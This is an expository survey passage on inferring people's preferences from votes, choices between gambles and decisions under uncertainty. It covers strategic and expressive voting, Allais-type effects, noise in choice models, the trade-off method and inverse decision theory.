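### When everyone votes for the option they like less

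In theory the bias can affect every ballot. Borah considers an electorate in which everyone prefers B to A but thinks A morally better. One randomly drawn vote decides the outcome, as in the experiment by Feddersen and colleagues, but nobody can abstain. If everyone respects monotonicity, everyone votes for B, however many voters there are. But if they value lotteries by Borah's formula, with enough weight on the expressive part, everyone votes for B when the electorate is small enough and for A when it is large enough.

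We can see how this happens with the numbers from the dictator example, where the selfish option, B, was worth 1.2 overall and the moral option, A, was worth 1. Suppose a voter expects everyone else to vote for A. If she does too, A is certain, which is worth 1. If she votes for B, she creates a 1/*n* chance of getting B, where *n* is the number of voters, but the moral outcome is no longer certain. With nine voters, voting for B is worth 1.001, so she votes for B. With ten, it is worth 0.998, so she votes for A.

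If she expects everyone else to vote for B, voting for A gives A a small chance of winning, which she overweights when judging how moral her choice is. With these numbers, this is enough for her to vote for A in any electorate of three or more. So with ten or more voters, it is stable for everyone to vote for A but not for everyone to vote for B. They then get A, which is worth 1 to each of them, when they could have had B, which is worth 1.2. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky called this *inefficient unanimity* in 1984. In their version, no vote had any chance of deciding the result, whereas in Borah's every vote has some.

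An observer of this election would see a unanimous vote for A and might wrongly feel very sure that people wanted it. More voters would make the observer even surer, but letting one voter decide alone would reveal the mistake. Borah's result proves only that this can happen, and none of the experiments above came close to unanimity. The result also requires everyone to care a good deal about the expressive side of their choice, and the many dictators who gave strangers no chance at all apparently didn't.

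Tyran and Wagner suggest the 2016 Brexit referendum as a real case of people backing a result they didn't want. Afterwards, many people who had voted to leave the European Union for patriotic reasons or in protest said they would have voted to remain had they known that leaving could win. Their regret doesn't quite fit the theory, because even in a close referendum one voter among millions has a tiny chance of deciding the result, and so risks little by voting in protest. These voters may have been thinking about whether their side could win rather than whether their own vote would matter.

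### Backing a second choice

With three candidates, a ballot can mislead an observer even if the voter cares only about who wins and respects monotonicity. Suppose a voter's utility is 10 if the liberal wins, 7 if the centrist wins and 0 if the conservative wins. The candidate with the most votes wins, and a coin toss settles ties. *Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kawai and Watanabe, 2010) adapts a standard formula for the value of a vote for each candidate. For each rival, the formula multiplies the difference in utility between the candidate and the rival by the chance of a close race, in which the two are level or the candidate is one vote behind. It then adds these products and halves the total, because one vote can only make or break a tie.

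Suppose the liberal and the centrist have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in a close race for first place, the liberal and the conservative also have a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the centrist and the conservative have an 8 in 10,000 chance. The values below are in ten-thousandths.

| Vote for | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | ½ × [1 × (10 − 7) + 1 × (10 − 0)] | 6.5 |
| Centrist | ½ × [1 × (7 − 10) + 8 × (7 − 0)] | 26.5 |
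| Conservative | ½ × [1 × (0 − 10) + 8 × (0 − 7)] | −33 |

She votes for the centrist because the centrist is much more likely than the liberal to be in a close race with the conservative. If the chance of that race were 2 in 10,000 instead of 8, a vote for the centrist would be worth only 5.5 and she would vote for the liberal. Political scientists call voters *strategic* if they take into account which races their vote might decide, and *sincere* if they always vote for their favourite.

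Her vote for the centrist is consistent with monotonicity. Compared with a vote for the liberal, it lowers the chance of her worst result by 3.5 in 10,000 and of her best result by 1.5 in 10,000. Neither vote dominates the other, so which she should choose depends on how much better she thinks the liberal is. Monotonicity rules out only a vote for the conservative, which raises the chance of her worst result and lowers the chances of the other two. From her ballot alone, the observer can infer only that the centrist isn't her last choice.

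An expressive motive can make such a ballot more informative. The centrist vote is better by only 0.002 on a scale where the best and worst results differ by 10. If voting for her favourite, the liberal, gives her more satisfaction than that, she does so. Recent theories therefore include both motives. *Political Competition and Strategic Voting in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Bernhardt, Krasa and Squintani, 2024) uses such a model to show how a candidate who can't win may still gain by entering a race.

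Moral reasoning can also lead people to vote for their second choice. *A theory of strategic voting with non-instrumental motives* includes ethical voters who follow whichever rule is best for their group, even if it requires some of them to abandon their favourite. In *Homo moralis goes to the voting booth*, Alger and Laslier (2021) consider voters who ask what would happen if a certain share of like-minded people voted as they do. Suppose 40% of an electorate supports the conservative, 35% the centrist and 25% the liberal, and both of the smaller groups like the conservative least. A liberal supporter will vote for the centrist if she imagines more than a fifth of liberal supporters doing the same, since that would put the centrist ahead. She does so even in an electorate so large that her own vote can't matter, and an observer who explained her vote by the chance of a tie would misjudge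 what she believes.

Even with two options, people who want the same thing but have different information can vote against their own evidence. Alger and Laslier discuss juries, where a vote matters only if the other jurors have voted in a particular way. Suppose a conviction needs all three jurors, guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and each juror has separate evidence that is right 70% of the time. One juror's evidence points to innocence, so on that evidence alone the chance of guilt is 30%. But her vote matters only if both of the others vote to convict. If they follow their evidence, two pieces of evidence point to guilt and only hers points to innocence, so the chance of guilt is 70% and she votes to convict. An observer who took her vote as a report of her own evidence would wrongly conclude that it pointed to guilt. Monotonicity doesn't help here because she wants to convict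 the guilty and acquit the innocent, and doesn't value a conviction for its own sake.

### Recovering preferences from election returns

Kawai and Watanabe tried to separate voters' preferences from strategy using results from Japanese general elections. They had only vote totals by municipality, not individual ballots, and each electoral district contained several municipalities. Voters within a district face the same candidates and have similar information about who is likely to win. Differences between municipalities in the same district can therefore reveal how age, income and other characteristics relate to preferences, as long as the analysis allows for people who don't vote for their favourite.

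Comparing similar municipalities in different districts can reveal strategic voting. Two liberal towns, one in a liberal district and one in a conservative district, should vote alike if everyone votes sincerely and the candidates are similar. If many people vote strategically, the town in the conservative district may favor the centrist because its voters think the liberal can't win there. The size of such differences indicates how many people vote strategically.

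In the published version, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) estimate that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that between 1.4% and 4.2% voted for someone other than their favourite. Most strategic voters evidently had no reason to abandon their favourite. The estimates are ranges because the same preferences can lead to different results depending on which candidates voters expect to be in contention. Earlier studies counted only people who abandoned their favourite, so they missed most strategic voters.

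To get this far, Kawai and Watanabe had to assume a good deal about voters:

- Every voter is either sincere or strategic, and nobody votes expressively.
- Strategic voters maximise expected utility, and everyone in a district has the same beliefs about close races.
- Preferences depend on the characteristics of voters and candidates in a stable way, apart from random differences between people and municipalities.
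- Abstention can be ignored.

A small share of strategic votes can change the result in many seats. In their 2010 working paper, Kawai and Watanabe put the share of voters who abandoned their favourite slightly higher, at 2.4% to 5.5%. They also simulated an election in which everyone voted sincerely. In the simulation, one party gained between 17 and 40 of the 175 seats, and another lost between 20 and 45.

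Bandwagon voting is a problem for this method because it could produce the same differences between towns as strategic voting. Voters in the liberal town in a conservative district might turn to the centrist to prevent a conservative win, or because they like to back someone popular. The model would count their votes as strategic either way. That is correct if they want to prevent a conservative win, since their votes then reflect preferences about the result. But if they are backing the centrist for being popular, their votes are weak evidence of whom they want in office.

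## Separating the value of outcomes from risk attitudes and beliefs

A ballot or a library slip shows at best which of two results a person prefers. Someone acting on her behalf often also needs to know how strongly she prefers it. Her choices between gambles can help, because they show what chance of a better result she would accept in place of a sure thing. But these choices also depend on her attitude to risk and her beliefs about the odds. Suppose that her preferences satisfy monotonicity and that she cares only about outcomes, but that she may violate expected utility.

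A person might find €36 for sure exactly as good as a coin toss that pays €100 or nothing. If she maximises expected utility, and we set the utility of nothing at 0 and of €100 at 1, then €36 has a utility of 0.5, so the first €36 matters as much to her as the next €64. Her utility is *concave*, which means that each extra euro adds less than the one before. But she might instead value every euro equally and multiply the utility of the €100 by 0.36 rather than by its probability of 0.5. This multiplier is called a *decision weight*. Her choice also fits a combination of concave utility and a decision weight other than 0.5. If her utility is the square root of the amount and the weight is 0.6, the coin toss has a value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which equals the utility of €36.

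The difference matters even where there is no risk. Suppose her assistant can get her either €50 in each of two months or €110 in one month and nothing in the other, and her utility adds up across months. If she values every euro equally, she wants the €110. But her answer about the coin toss also fits maximising expected utility, with utility equal to the amount raised to the power 0.678. If this describes her, the two payments of €50 are worth about 17% more to her than the €110. An assistant who knows only about the coin toss can't tell which to arrange. Even a utility function that correctly describes her choices between gambles may not apply to payments in different months, and those choices can't show whether it does.

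### The evidence against expected utility

If everyone maximised expected utility, the €36 would settle the matter. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) recount in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that 80% took the sure 3,000, but 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. Economists call this switch the *common ratio effect*, because both chances of winning shrink by the same ratio from the first pair to the second. As with the €70 and €100 prizes earlier, no set of utilities can explain both choices if people maximise expected utility, but probability weighting can.

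Allais's own choice problems, with prizes of 1 million and 5 million, show the related *common consequence effect*. In one problem, both options include an 89% chance of 1 million. Many people switch to the riskier option when this becomes an 89% chance of nothing in both.

In *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2023), Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann count how often experiments find these effects and give the count from an earlier survey of Allais's problem.

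| Effect | Experimental designs | Usual effect | No effect | Reverse effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ratio | 143 | 85 | 43 | 15 |
| Allais's problem | 81 | 38 | 27 | 16 |

These designs are not a fair sample of the gambles people face. Of the 143, 48 use Kahneman and Tversky's exact odds. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) re-analysed both surveys in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*. At Kahneman and Tversky's odds, the share of people who switched in the usual direction exceeded the share who switched the other way by 30 percentage points, compared with 19 points at other odds. For Allais's problem, the gap was 17 points at his own odds, but at other odds slightly more people switched in the reverse direction.

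### How much of the effect is noise

People who maximise expected utility can also seem to show the common ratio effect if they make mistakes. Suppose €70 has a utility of 0.85 for someone, and an 80% chance of €100 has an expected utility of 0.80. If she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 20, she takes the sure €70 73% of the time. Dividing both chances by four shrinks the gap in expected utility from 0.05 to 0.0125, so she makes more mistakes and chooses a 25% chance of €70 over a 20% chance of €100 only 56% of the time. An observer could mistake this drop for a change in her attitude to risk.

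Noise can even turn a majority into a minority. Suppose two thirds of people prefer the safer option in both pairs and one third prefer the riskier option. Everyone follows their preference when the safer option is certain. When both options are unlikely to pay out, those who prefer the safer one choose at random, while the rest still choose the riskier one. The share choosing the safer option then falls from two thirds to one third, although people violate expected utility only by mistake.

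McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024) by asking for valuations. For example, someone might state what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of €100, and then what prize would make a 25% chance of winning as good as a 20% chance of €100. Apart from noise, an expected utility maximiser gives the same answer to both questions. Someone whose utility equals money, but who treats 80% as 60%, 25% as 30% and 20% as 25%, answers €60 and then about €83. Among 900 people online, the team found no evidence of a systematic preference of this kind.

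Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that noise can also distort valuations. If utility is concave, noise shifts the average stated amount, and by more in one task than in the other. This shift alone doesn't explain the 2024 result, because equal noise in both tasks would make the common ratio effect look stronger. But they also prove that expected utility maximisers can produce any pair of averages under other patterns of noise.

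They prefer to rely on choices, and they accept the effect only if most people take the safer option in one pair and most take the riskier option in the other. By this standard, 41% of the 143 designs show the effect and 7% show the reverse. In the choices that McGranaghan's team collected, both figures are 10%. The standard can mislead when people differ, because the crowd described above would count as showing the effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that a test which allows for that much noise almost never detects anything. They simulated 10,000 experiments on a chooser who weights probabilities. The test that allows for the noise rejected expected utility in three of them, and the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

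Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, found that people's valuations also depend on how the question is asked. They had 252 people value gambles such as a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3. When people answered by naming a prize to be won with a 20% chance, they valued the 2% chance of $30 more highly on average, but when they answered by naming a chance of winning $30, they valued the 20% chance of $3 more highly. So the woman's €36 may partly reflect how the observer asked. In Shubatt and Yang's model, a single valuation can mislead, but the difference between two equally difficult valuations is still informative. They think the paired tasks from 2024 meet this condition.

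*Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) uses response times to separate preferences from noise. The researchers had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices eleven times. People usually decide faster when they like one option much more than the other, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. Suppose we count how often a student has chosen each option within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If the sure option is ahead at some point and never behind, then every model that fits the data, within a very broad class, implies that the student prefers it, whatever the shape of the noise.

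This test was conclusive in about nine out of ten cases. In the three common ratio problems, between 9% and 14% of students preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, and between 52% and 65% did when both options had a low chance of winning. Two of the three common consequence problems showed smaller shifts, from 37% to 52% and from 34% to 53%, and the third showed none. It is hard to see how noise could produce the common ratio results, but a few problems can't show how common the effect is at other odds.

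In a 2026 paper, McGranaghan and colleagues tested a wider range of odds, with 2,102 people and 20 combinations. They found a modest common ratio effect. It grew as the scaled-down chances became smaller, and it disappeared at the largest ratios. The common consequence effect was reversed over much of the range. People also tended to like adding a little risk to a sure payment. For example, someone might prefer a sure $27 to a 90% chance of $35, but prefer a 10% chance of playing that gamble, with $27 otherwise, to the sure $27. The researchers found no prominent theory, including cumulative prospect theory, that fits all these results.

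A better-designed choice could remove part of the problem with noise. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) proposes keeping the sure 3,000 but offering a different gamble against it, with a 20% chance of 4,000, a 75% chance of 3,000 and a 5% chance of nothing. Taking this gamble means giving up a 25% chance of 3,000 for a 20% chance of 4,000, the same trade people make when they choose the 20% chance of 4,000 over the 25% chance of 3,000. The gap in expected utility is therefore the same in both pairs, and equal noise leads the same share of people to choose the riskier option in each. Allais's original choices already have this property, so shrinking gaps can't explain them, though extra mistakes with complicated gambles could.

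The observer has to ask the woman with the €36 more questions, because it is unsafe to assume either that she maximises expected utility (given the Zurich results) or that she has some standard set of weights (given the 2026 results).

### Finding utility without knowing the weights

Doubling the prize wouldn't help the observer distinguish between the three explanations above, because they all predict that she would accept €72 for a coin toss that pays €200 or nothing. The observer needs questions in which the weight cancels out.

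Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published such a method in 1996, known as the *trade-off method*. It works as follows with a fair coin.

1. The observer picks a starting amount, say €36, and two smaller amounts, say €18 and nothing.
2. The woman compares a toss that pays €36 on heads and €18 on tails with one that pays *x*₁ on heads and nothing on tails. The observer adjusts *x*₁ until she finds them equally good.
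3. She compares *x*₁ on heads and €18 on tails with *x*₂ on heads and nothing on tails, and the observer adjusts *x*₂ in the same way.
4. The observer repeats this to find *x*₃ and further amounts.

Under rank-dependent utility, she gives the better result, heads, some weight *w* and tails the weight 1 − *w*. Her answer in step 2 means that

*w*U(*x*₁) + (1 − *w*)U(0) = *w*U(36) + (1 − *w*)U(18).

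Moving the terms for heads to one side gives

*w*[U(*x*₁) − U(36)] = (1 − *w*)[U(18) − U(0)].

Step 3 gives the same equation with *x*₂ in place of *x*₁ and *x*₁ in place of 36:

*w*[U(*x*₂) − U(*x*₁)] = (1 − *w*)[U(18) − U(0)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal, and dividing both by *w* leaves

U(*x*₂) − U(*x*₁) = U(*x*₁) − U(36).

She therefore values the step from €36 to *x*₁ as much as the step from *x*₁ to *x*₂, whatever *w* is. The table shows what she would say under each explanation of the €36.

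| Utility | Weight on an even chance | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the amount | 0.36 | €68 | €100 | €132 |
| Amount to the power 0.678 | 0.50 | €74 | €119 | €171 |
| Square root of the amount | 0.60 | €78 | €136 | €210 |

Equal steps of €32 show that she values every euro equally over this range. Growing steps show concave utility, because she needs more money each time to gain the same utility. Once the observer knows her utility, they can work out the weight from the original question. For example, if utility equals money, €36 is 0.36 times €100, so the weight is 0.36.

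Besides monotonicity, the method requires the weight on heads to be the same in every question. The starting amount is above €18 because a rank-dependent person might change the weights if tails sometimes paid more than heads. The observer can check the assumption of constant weights by starting again with €9 in place of €18. The steps will be smaller, but they should imply the same utility function.

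A larger weakness is that errors carry forward, because each answer becomes part of the next question. Suppose the woman in the table's second row says €79 instead of €74 for *x*₁ and makes no other mistake. Her *x*₂ is then almost €6 too high and her *x*₃ about €6.50. The observer sees steps of €43, €46 and €53 instead of €38, €45 and €52, and so underestimates how concave her utility is. If the experimenter pays for one question drawn at random, she can also gain by exaggerating early answers, because they become the prizes in later questions.

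The answers could also reflect noise in her thinking rather than utility and weights. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) attributes all departures from risk-neutral bids in its experiment to noise in how people think about the gambles and to how they adjust their bids to allow for it. If that is why she says €36, the same noise could affect her answers to the trade-off questions.

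### What a finite set of choices can recover

The trade-off method gives utility at a handful of amounts. Whether asking more questions would eventually give the whole function depends on the questions and on how the analyst uses the answers. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) point out in *Recovering utility* that even if a person's complete preferences determine her utility function up to scale, the analyst's estimates may not approach that function. As data arrive, an analyst could report the correct function multiplied by a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Each of these functions fits her choices, but they approach a function that gives every amount the same utility.

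Chambers and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true utility function under these conditions:

- The prizes are amounts of money within a fixed range, and the analyst sets the utility of the smallest at 0 and the largest at 1.
- The person's preferences are continuous and respect monotonicity, with more money always at least as good.
- She follows expected utility when she knows the odds.
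- The choices eventually determine her preferences, which requires enough well-chosen questions.

Money helps here for the same reason as in the experiments on monotonicity: the analyst knows in advance that more is better.

A further theorem allows for mistakes. The options are now bundles that pay different amounts in different states. The analyst draws questions at random from the whole range and picks the utility function that agrees with the most choices. This works if utility is never too steep and if, on every question, the probability that the person chooses the option she prefers exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin. A Boltzmann-rational person doesn't meet the second condition, because her choices approach a coin toss as the options get closer in value. Even when both conditions hold, halving the guaranteed error can take 16 times as many choices with two states.

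Neither theorem shows whether utility or weighting explains the €36. The theorem on mistakes recovers only the sure amount that a person finds as good as each bundle, which would be €36 for the coin toss. The other theorem recovers the utility of money, but it assumes expected utility for known odds, which rules out a weight of 0.36.

Badly chosen questions can make a huge dataset useless for testing whether people maximise expected utility. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws the prizes at random from a continuous range, the answers will fit expected utility with probability one, whatever people choose. Since new amounts keep appearing, the analyst can always find utilities for them that explain the answers. In choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, they found no violations of expected utility. They add that a machine-learning model trained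 on such data can't learn the difference between expected utility and other theories either. Requiring utility to rise with money helps somewhat. Of the 2,035 people whose questions could then reveal a violation, 414 committed one. But an experimenter has to use the same prizes repeatedly, as Allais did, to detect his pattern.

### When the observer doesn't know what the person believes

The woman knew that the coin was fair. Suppose she instead finds €36 as good as a bet that pays €100 if her football team wins. She may value every euro equally and think her team has a 36% chance of winning, or she may think the chance is 50% and have concave utility. If the first explanation is true but an observer assumes she thinks the chance is 50%, the observer will wrongly conclude that she dislikes risk or gets less from each additional euro.

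An observer can measure a person's beliefs separately by keeping the prize fixed. She compares €100 if her team wins with €100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and the observer varies the share of red balls until she is indifferent. Both bets pay €100 or nothing, so her utility for money doesn't affect the result, and neither does probability weighting if she weights both kinds of chance alike. If she is indifferent at 40% red balls, she acts as if her team had a 40% chance of winning.

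Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people prefer bets with known odds. Someone with that preference would swap the bet on her team for a draw from an urn with fewer red balls than her belief implies. Money may also be worth more to her if her team wins, perhaps because she wants to celebrate. If she thinks the chance of a win is 50% but €100 is worth twice as much to her after one, she will value the bet on her team as much as a two-thirds chance of €100 from the urn. An observer would wrongly conclude that she thinks her team has a two-thirds chance of winning. Chambers and colleagues show that choices can reveal beliefs and utility together, but they assume that money has the same utility in every state.

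The trade-off method avoids the problem when the observer needs only her utility. If "my team wins" replaces heads, the weight on that event still cancels, even if nobody knows how likely she thinks a win is. But the money must again be worth the same to her whether her team wins or loses.

### Learning from decisions under uncertainty

Outside the laboratory, there is usually no urn to compare a decision with. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell studied what an observer can learn from watching someone decide under uncertainty. They built on *inverse decision theory*, which aims to work out how a person weighs one kind of mistake against another. Richard Swartz and co-authors had earlier applied it to doctors' treatment decisions.

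Suppose a doctor treats patients with a 20% risk of a disease but not those with a 10% risk. Let *M* be the loss from missing a case and *N* the loss from a needless treatment, each compared with the right decision for that patient. If the doctor minimises expected loss, treating at 20% means 0.2*M* is at least 0.8*N*, so *M* is at least 4*N*. Not treating at 10% means 0.1*M* is at most 0.9*N*, so *M* is at most 9*N*. The doctor therefore counts a missed case as 4 to 9 times as bad as a needless treatment.

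Laidlaw and Russell scale the losses so that a needless treatment has a loss of *c* and a missed case has a loss of 1 − *c*. The best rule is then to treat whenever the risk is at least *c*. In the example, *c* lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and decisions about patients with risks in that range would narrow it further.

Their main theorem gives the number of patients the observer needs to estimate *c*. Suppose that, for some small margin ε, at least a share *k*ε of patients have a risk within ε above the threshold, and at least the same share have a risk within ε below it. Then the observer can estimate *c* to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after about ln(2/δ)/(*k*ε) decisions, because that many decisions will probably include at least one patient just above the threshold and one just below. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, *k* is 1, and 74 patients are enough to find the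 threshold to within five percentage points with 95% probability. If patients near the threshold are one-tenth as common, the observer needs ten times as many patients.

The observer can't learn about this trade-off from easy cases. If tests always showed for certain who had the disease, every doctor would treat the sick and leave the healthy alone, whether they cared most about missed cases or about needless treatments, and no amount of data would reveal *c*. The observer can therefore learn more about preferences from uncertain decisions than from obvious ones, but has to know what the doctor believed to do so.

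The theorem assumes that the doctor and the observer both know each patient's risk, given what the doctor saw. Suppose instead that the doctor thinks the risks are 40% and 20%, while the observer thinks they are 20% and 10%. The same decisions then mean that the doctor weighs a missed case between 1.5 and 4 times as heavily as a needless treatment, but the observer will still conclude that the ratio is between 4 and 9.

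Laidlaw and Russell allow for some imperfect doctors, such as an emergency room doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, they can work out the risk from those two measurements alone and find the threshold as before. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, they may still be able to find the threshold, but they need a further technical assumption and many more decisions. The number of decisions needed then grows with the square of the desired precision, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

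They also suggest checking whether a doctor uses different thresholds for patients with and without insurance. Beliefs complicate this comparison too, because a doctor who is slower to treat uninsured patients may care less about missing their heart attacks, or may wrongly believe that these patients are less likely to have one.

Finally, the theorem assumes expected utility. Suppose the doctor instead weights the chances of mistakes as in the earlier examples, counting 10% as 0.15, 20% as 0.25, 80% as 0.60 and 90% as 0.70, and finds the two kinds of correct decision equally good. Treating at 20% then means that 0.25*M* is at least 0.60*N*, and not treating at 10% means that 0.15*M* is at most 0.70*N*. The doctor therefore considers a missed case between 2.4 and 4.7 times as bad as a needless treatment. Laidlaw and Russell left this possibility to later work, and researchers such as Lazzati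 and Metelli have since studied how to learn risk attitudes from sequences of actions.

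## Choosing a model of inconsistent choice

People often choose differently when they face the same choice twice. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015), Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 students ten questions about gambles, and repeated each question several times with others in between. Ninety percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question. No strict, fixed ranking fits such answers, so an observer also needs a model of the inconsistency.

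The usual model is the *logit rule*. If options *x* and *y* have expected utilities *U*(*x*) and *U*(*y*), the person chooses *x* with probability

exp(β*U*(*x*)) / [exp(β*U*(*x*)) + exp(β*U*(*y*))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[*U*(*x*) − *U*(*y*)])).

This is Boltzmann rationality under another name. It describes someone who adds a random error to each utility and then picks the option with the higher total. The errors must follow the type I extreme value distribution, and a larger β means smaller errors.

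### How noise in utility hides risk aversion

To estimate how risk-averse someone is, economists often assume *constant relative risk aversion*. The utility of an amount *x* is then *x*^(1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*), or the logarithm of *x* when *r* is 1. Someone with an *r* of 0 cares only about the average payout, and a higher *r* means more risk aversion. Multiplying every prize by the same number doesn't change which gamble the person prefers.

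Suppose people choose between €5 for sure and a coin toss that pays €60 or €1. The table shows how much the toss is worth to people with different values of *r*, and how often they choose it under the logit rule when β is 1.

| *r* | Sure amount as good as the toss | Chance of choosing the toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €7.75 | 0.61 |
| 2 | €1.97 | 0.42 |
| 5 | €1.19 | 0.47 |
| 11 | €1.07 | 0.49 |

As *r* rises, the toss is worth less to people, but beyond an *r* of about 2 they choose it more often. This happens because of the scale of the utility function. When *r* is 11, €1 has a utility of −0.1, while €5 and €60 both have a utility of almost exactly 0. The toss is therefore only 0.05 units of utility worse than the sure €5. Errors of the usual size are much larger than that difference, even though this person strongly prefers the €5 in money terms.

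Suppose the observer sees someone take the toss 47% of the time. Her *r* could be 5, which makes the toss worth €1.19 to her, or 1.33, which makes it worth €4.08. Asking the same question a thousand more times would make the observer surer of the 47%, but not of which *r* is hers. And if she never takes the toss, the best estimate of her *r* is just under 2, where the chance of taking it is lowest, even if her true *r* is 11.

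Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, prove that this problem is general. They call one gamble riskier than another if people with low risk aversion prefer it and people with high risk aversion prefer the other. For every such pair, the chance of choosing the riskier gamble rises again as risk aversion increases beyond some level. This holds for both standard families of utility functions, constant relative and constant absolute risk aversion. It also holds for other error distributions, as long as the errors are independent and have the same distribution for both gambles.

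The turning point can be at ordinary levels of risk aversion. In their example, the gamble pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise, and the chance of choosing it over a sure $5 starts to rise at an *r* of 0.75, which is also their preferred estimate of the average *r* in a sample of 253 Danes. Larger numbers make the problem worse. If we count the coin toss above in cents instead of euros and leave β at 1, nobody's preferences change, but the rule implies that everyone, however risk-averse, takes the toss at least 49% of the time.

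A model is *monotone in risk aversion* if more risk-averse people are never more likely to choose the riskier option. This differs from the monotonicity defined earlier, which is a condition on how one person ranks lotteries. The utility functions in the table all satisfy the earlier condition, but the logit rule built on them is not monotone in risk aversion.

### Putting the noise in the preference

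Apesteguia and Ballester recommend moving the error from the utilities to *r*. In a *random parameter model*, a person's *r* varies around its usual value from one occasion to the next, and each time she chooses whatever is best for her current *r*. With the coin toss, she takes the €5 whenever her current *r* is above 1.22. She does so more often if her usual *r* is higher, so the model is monotone in risk aversion. For the Danish sample, this model gives an average *r* of 0.75, compared with 0.66 under the logit rule. The gap is larger among the most risk-averse people, at 1.87 compared with 1.46.

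The drawback of the random parameter model is that it assigns zero probability to choosing a dominated option, because a person prefers more money to less whatever her *r* is that day. But people do choose dominated options. The Danish questions included a few choices between two sure amounts, such as 2,000 and 3,850 kroner, and three people took the smaller amount every time. Under this model, a single misclick of that kind would rule out every possible value of *r*.

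Researchers therefore add a *tremble*, a fixed chance that the person picks the opposite of what she wants. This accounts for misclicks but not for Birnbaum's gambles, where most people chose the dominated gamble until the display lined up the tickets. The same tremble can't fit the choices people made under both displays. The logit rule doesn't explain that majority either, because it gives dominated options, which have lower expected utility, some chance of being chosen but always less than one half.

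### The case for keeping noise in the comparison

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, think the criticism is valid but goes too far. They object to requiring that the chance of choosing the safer option rise with risk aversion for every pair that Apesteguia and Ballester consider. Suppose one gamble pays 4, 9 or 12 with equal chances, and a safer one pays 4 with a one-third chance and otherwise 10. Someone extremely risk-averse cares almost only about the worst result, which is 4 in both, so she is nearly indifferent between them. The people who most strongly prefer the safer gamble are those with an *r* of about 6. A model may therefore be realistic in having the extremely risk-averse person choose almost at random.

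Keffert and Schweizer measure the strength of a preference by a *premium*, the amount of money we would have to add to every prize of the worse option to make it as good as the better one. Their weaker test requires a model to be monotone in risk aversion only for pairs where the premium in favour of the safer option keeps rising with *r*. They prove that this includes every choice between a gamble and a sure amount. For the coin toss, the premium is €1.61 when *r* is 2, €3.20 when it is 5 and €3.67 when it is 11. So the logit rule applied to expected utility fails even this test, and they agree that researchers should use it with caution.

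Their alternative keeps the logit formula but applies it to the premium, so people make errors in money rather than in utility. The table shows the chance of choosing the coin toss under both alternatives. The errors have scale 1, in units of *r* in one column and in euros in the other.

| *r* | Noise in *r* | Noise in the premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
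| 11 | less than 0.001 | 0.02 |

We can't compare the amount of noise between the columns, but the values in both decrease with every row. Noise in the premium also leaves some chance of choosing a dominated option, and that chance is smaller when the option is much worse.

Keffert and Schweizer fitted five models to the Danish data, including these two and the ordinary logit rule. When they assumed equal noise for everyone, the logit rule compressed all 253 estimates of *r* into the range from −1 to 1. When they gave each person a separate noise level, the logit estimates mostly agreed with those of the other models, and no model clearly fitted best. So if an observer has asked someone many different questions, the choice of model may not matter much, provided that the observer estimates that person's noise level. An observer with answers to only one question can't estimate it, because a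 frequency of 47% then fits any *r* above 1.22 with a suitable β.

### Whether people want to be inconsistent

All these models treat at least part of a person's inconsistency as unintended, but she might choose randomly on purpose. Under expected utility, she gains nothing by doing so, because a random mixture of two lotteries is never better than both of them. She may gain, however, if she isn't sure how risk-averse to be and judges each lottery by whichever of several utility functions gives it the lowest value. If one lottery looks bad under one function and the other looks bad under another, a mixture may look tolerable under both.

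Such a person violates independence but can still satisfy monotonicity. Both can hold only when the options are themselves uncertain, because the better of two sure outcomes dominates any mixture of them.

Agranov and Ortoleva tested for deliberate mixing by asking students each question three times in a row, after telling them about the repetition. 71% still changed their answer to at least one question. The students hardly ever did this when one option was clearly better. In a separate test, 29% paid a small fee at least once to have a computer flip a coin for them. In a final questionnaire, 79% of those who had changed their answers across the three repetitions said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge.

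Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the inconsistency was deliberate. They assume that someone who sees the same question again a few seconds later doesn't make a new random error, and they acknowledge that without this assumption the data don't rule out random error as the explanation.

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) accept that some people like to randomise when they can, but doubt that this explains ordinary inconsistency. They point out that Agranov and Ortoleva's students wavered on the questions where the two gambles had similar average payouts. Their own experiment included many intermediate cases, and people chose less consistently the closer the gambles' expected utilities were, as the logit rule predicts.

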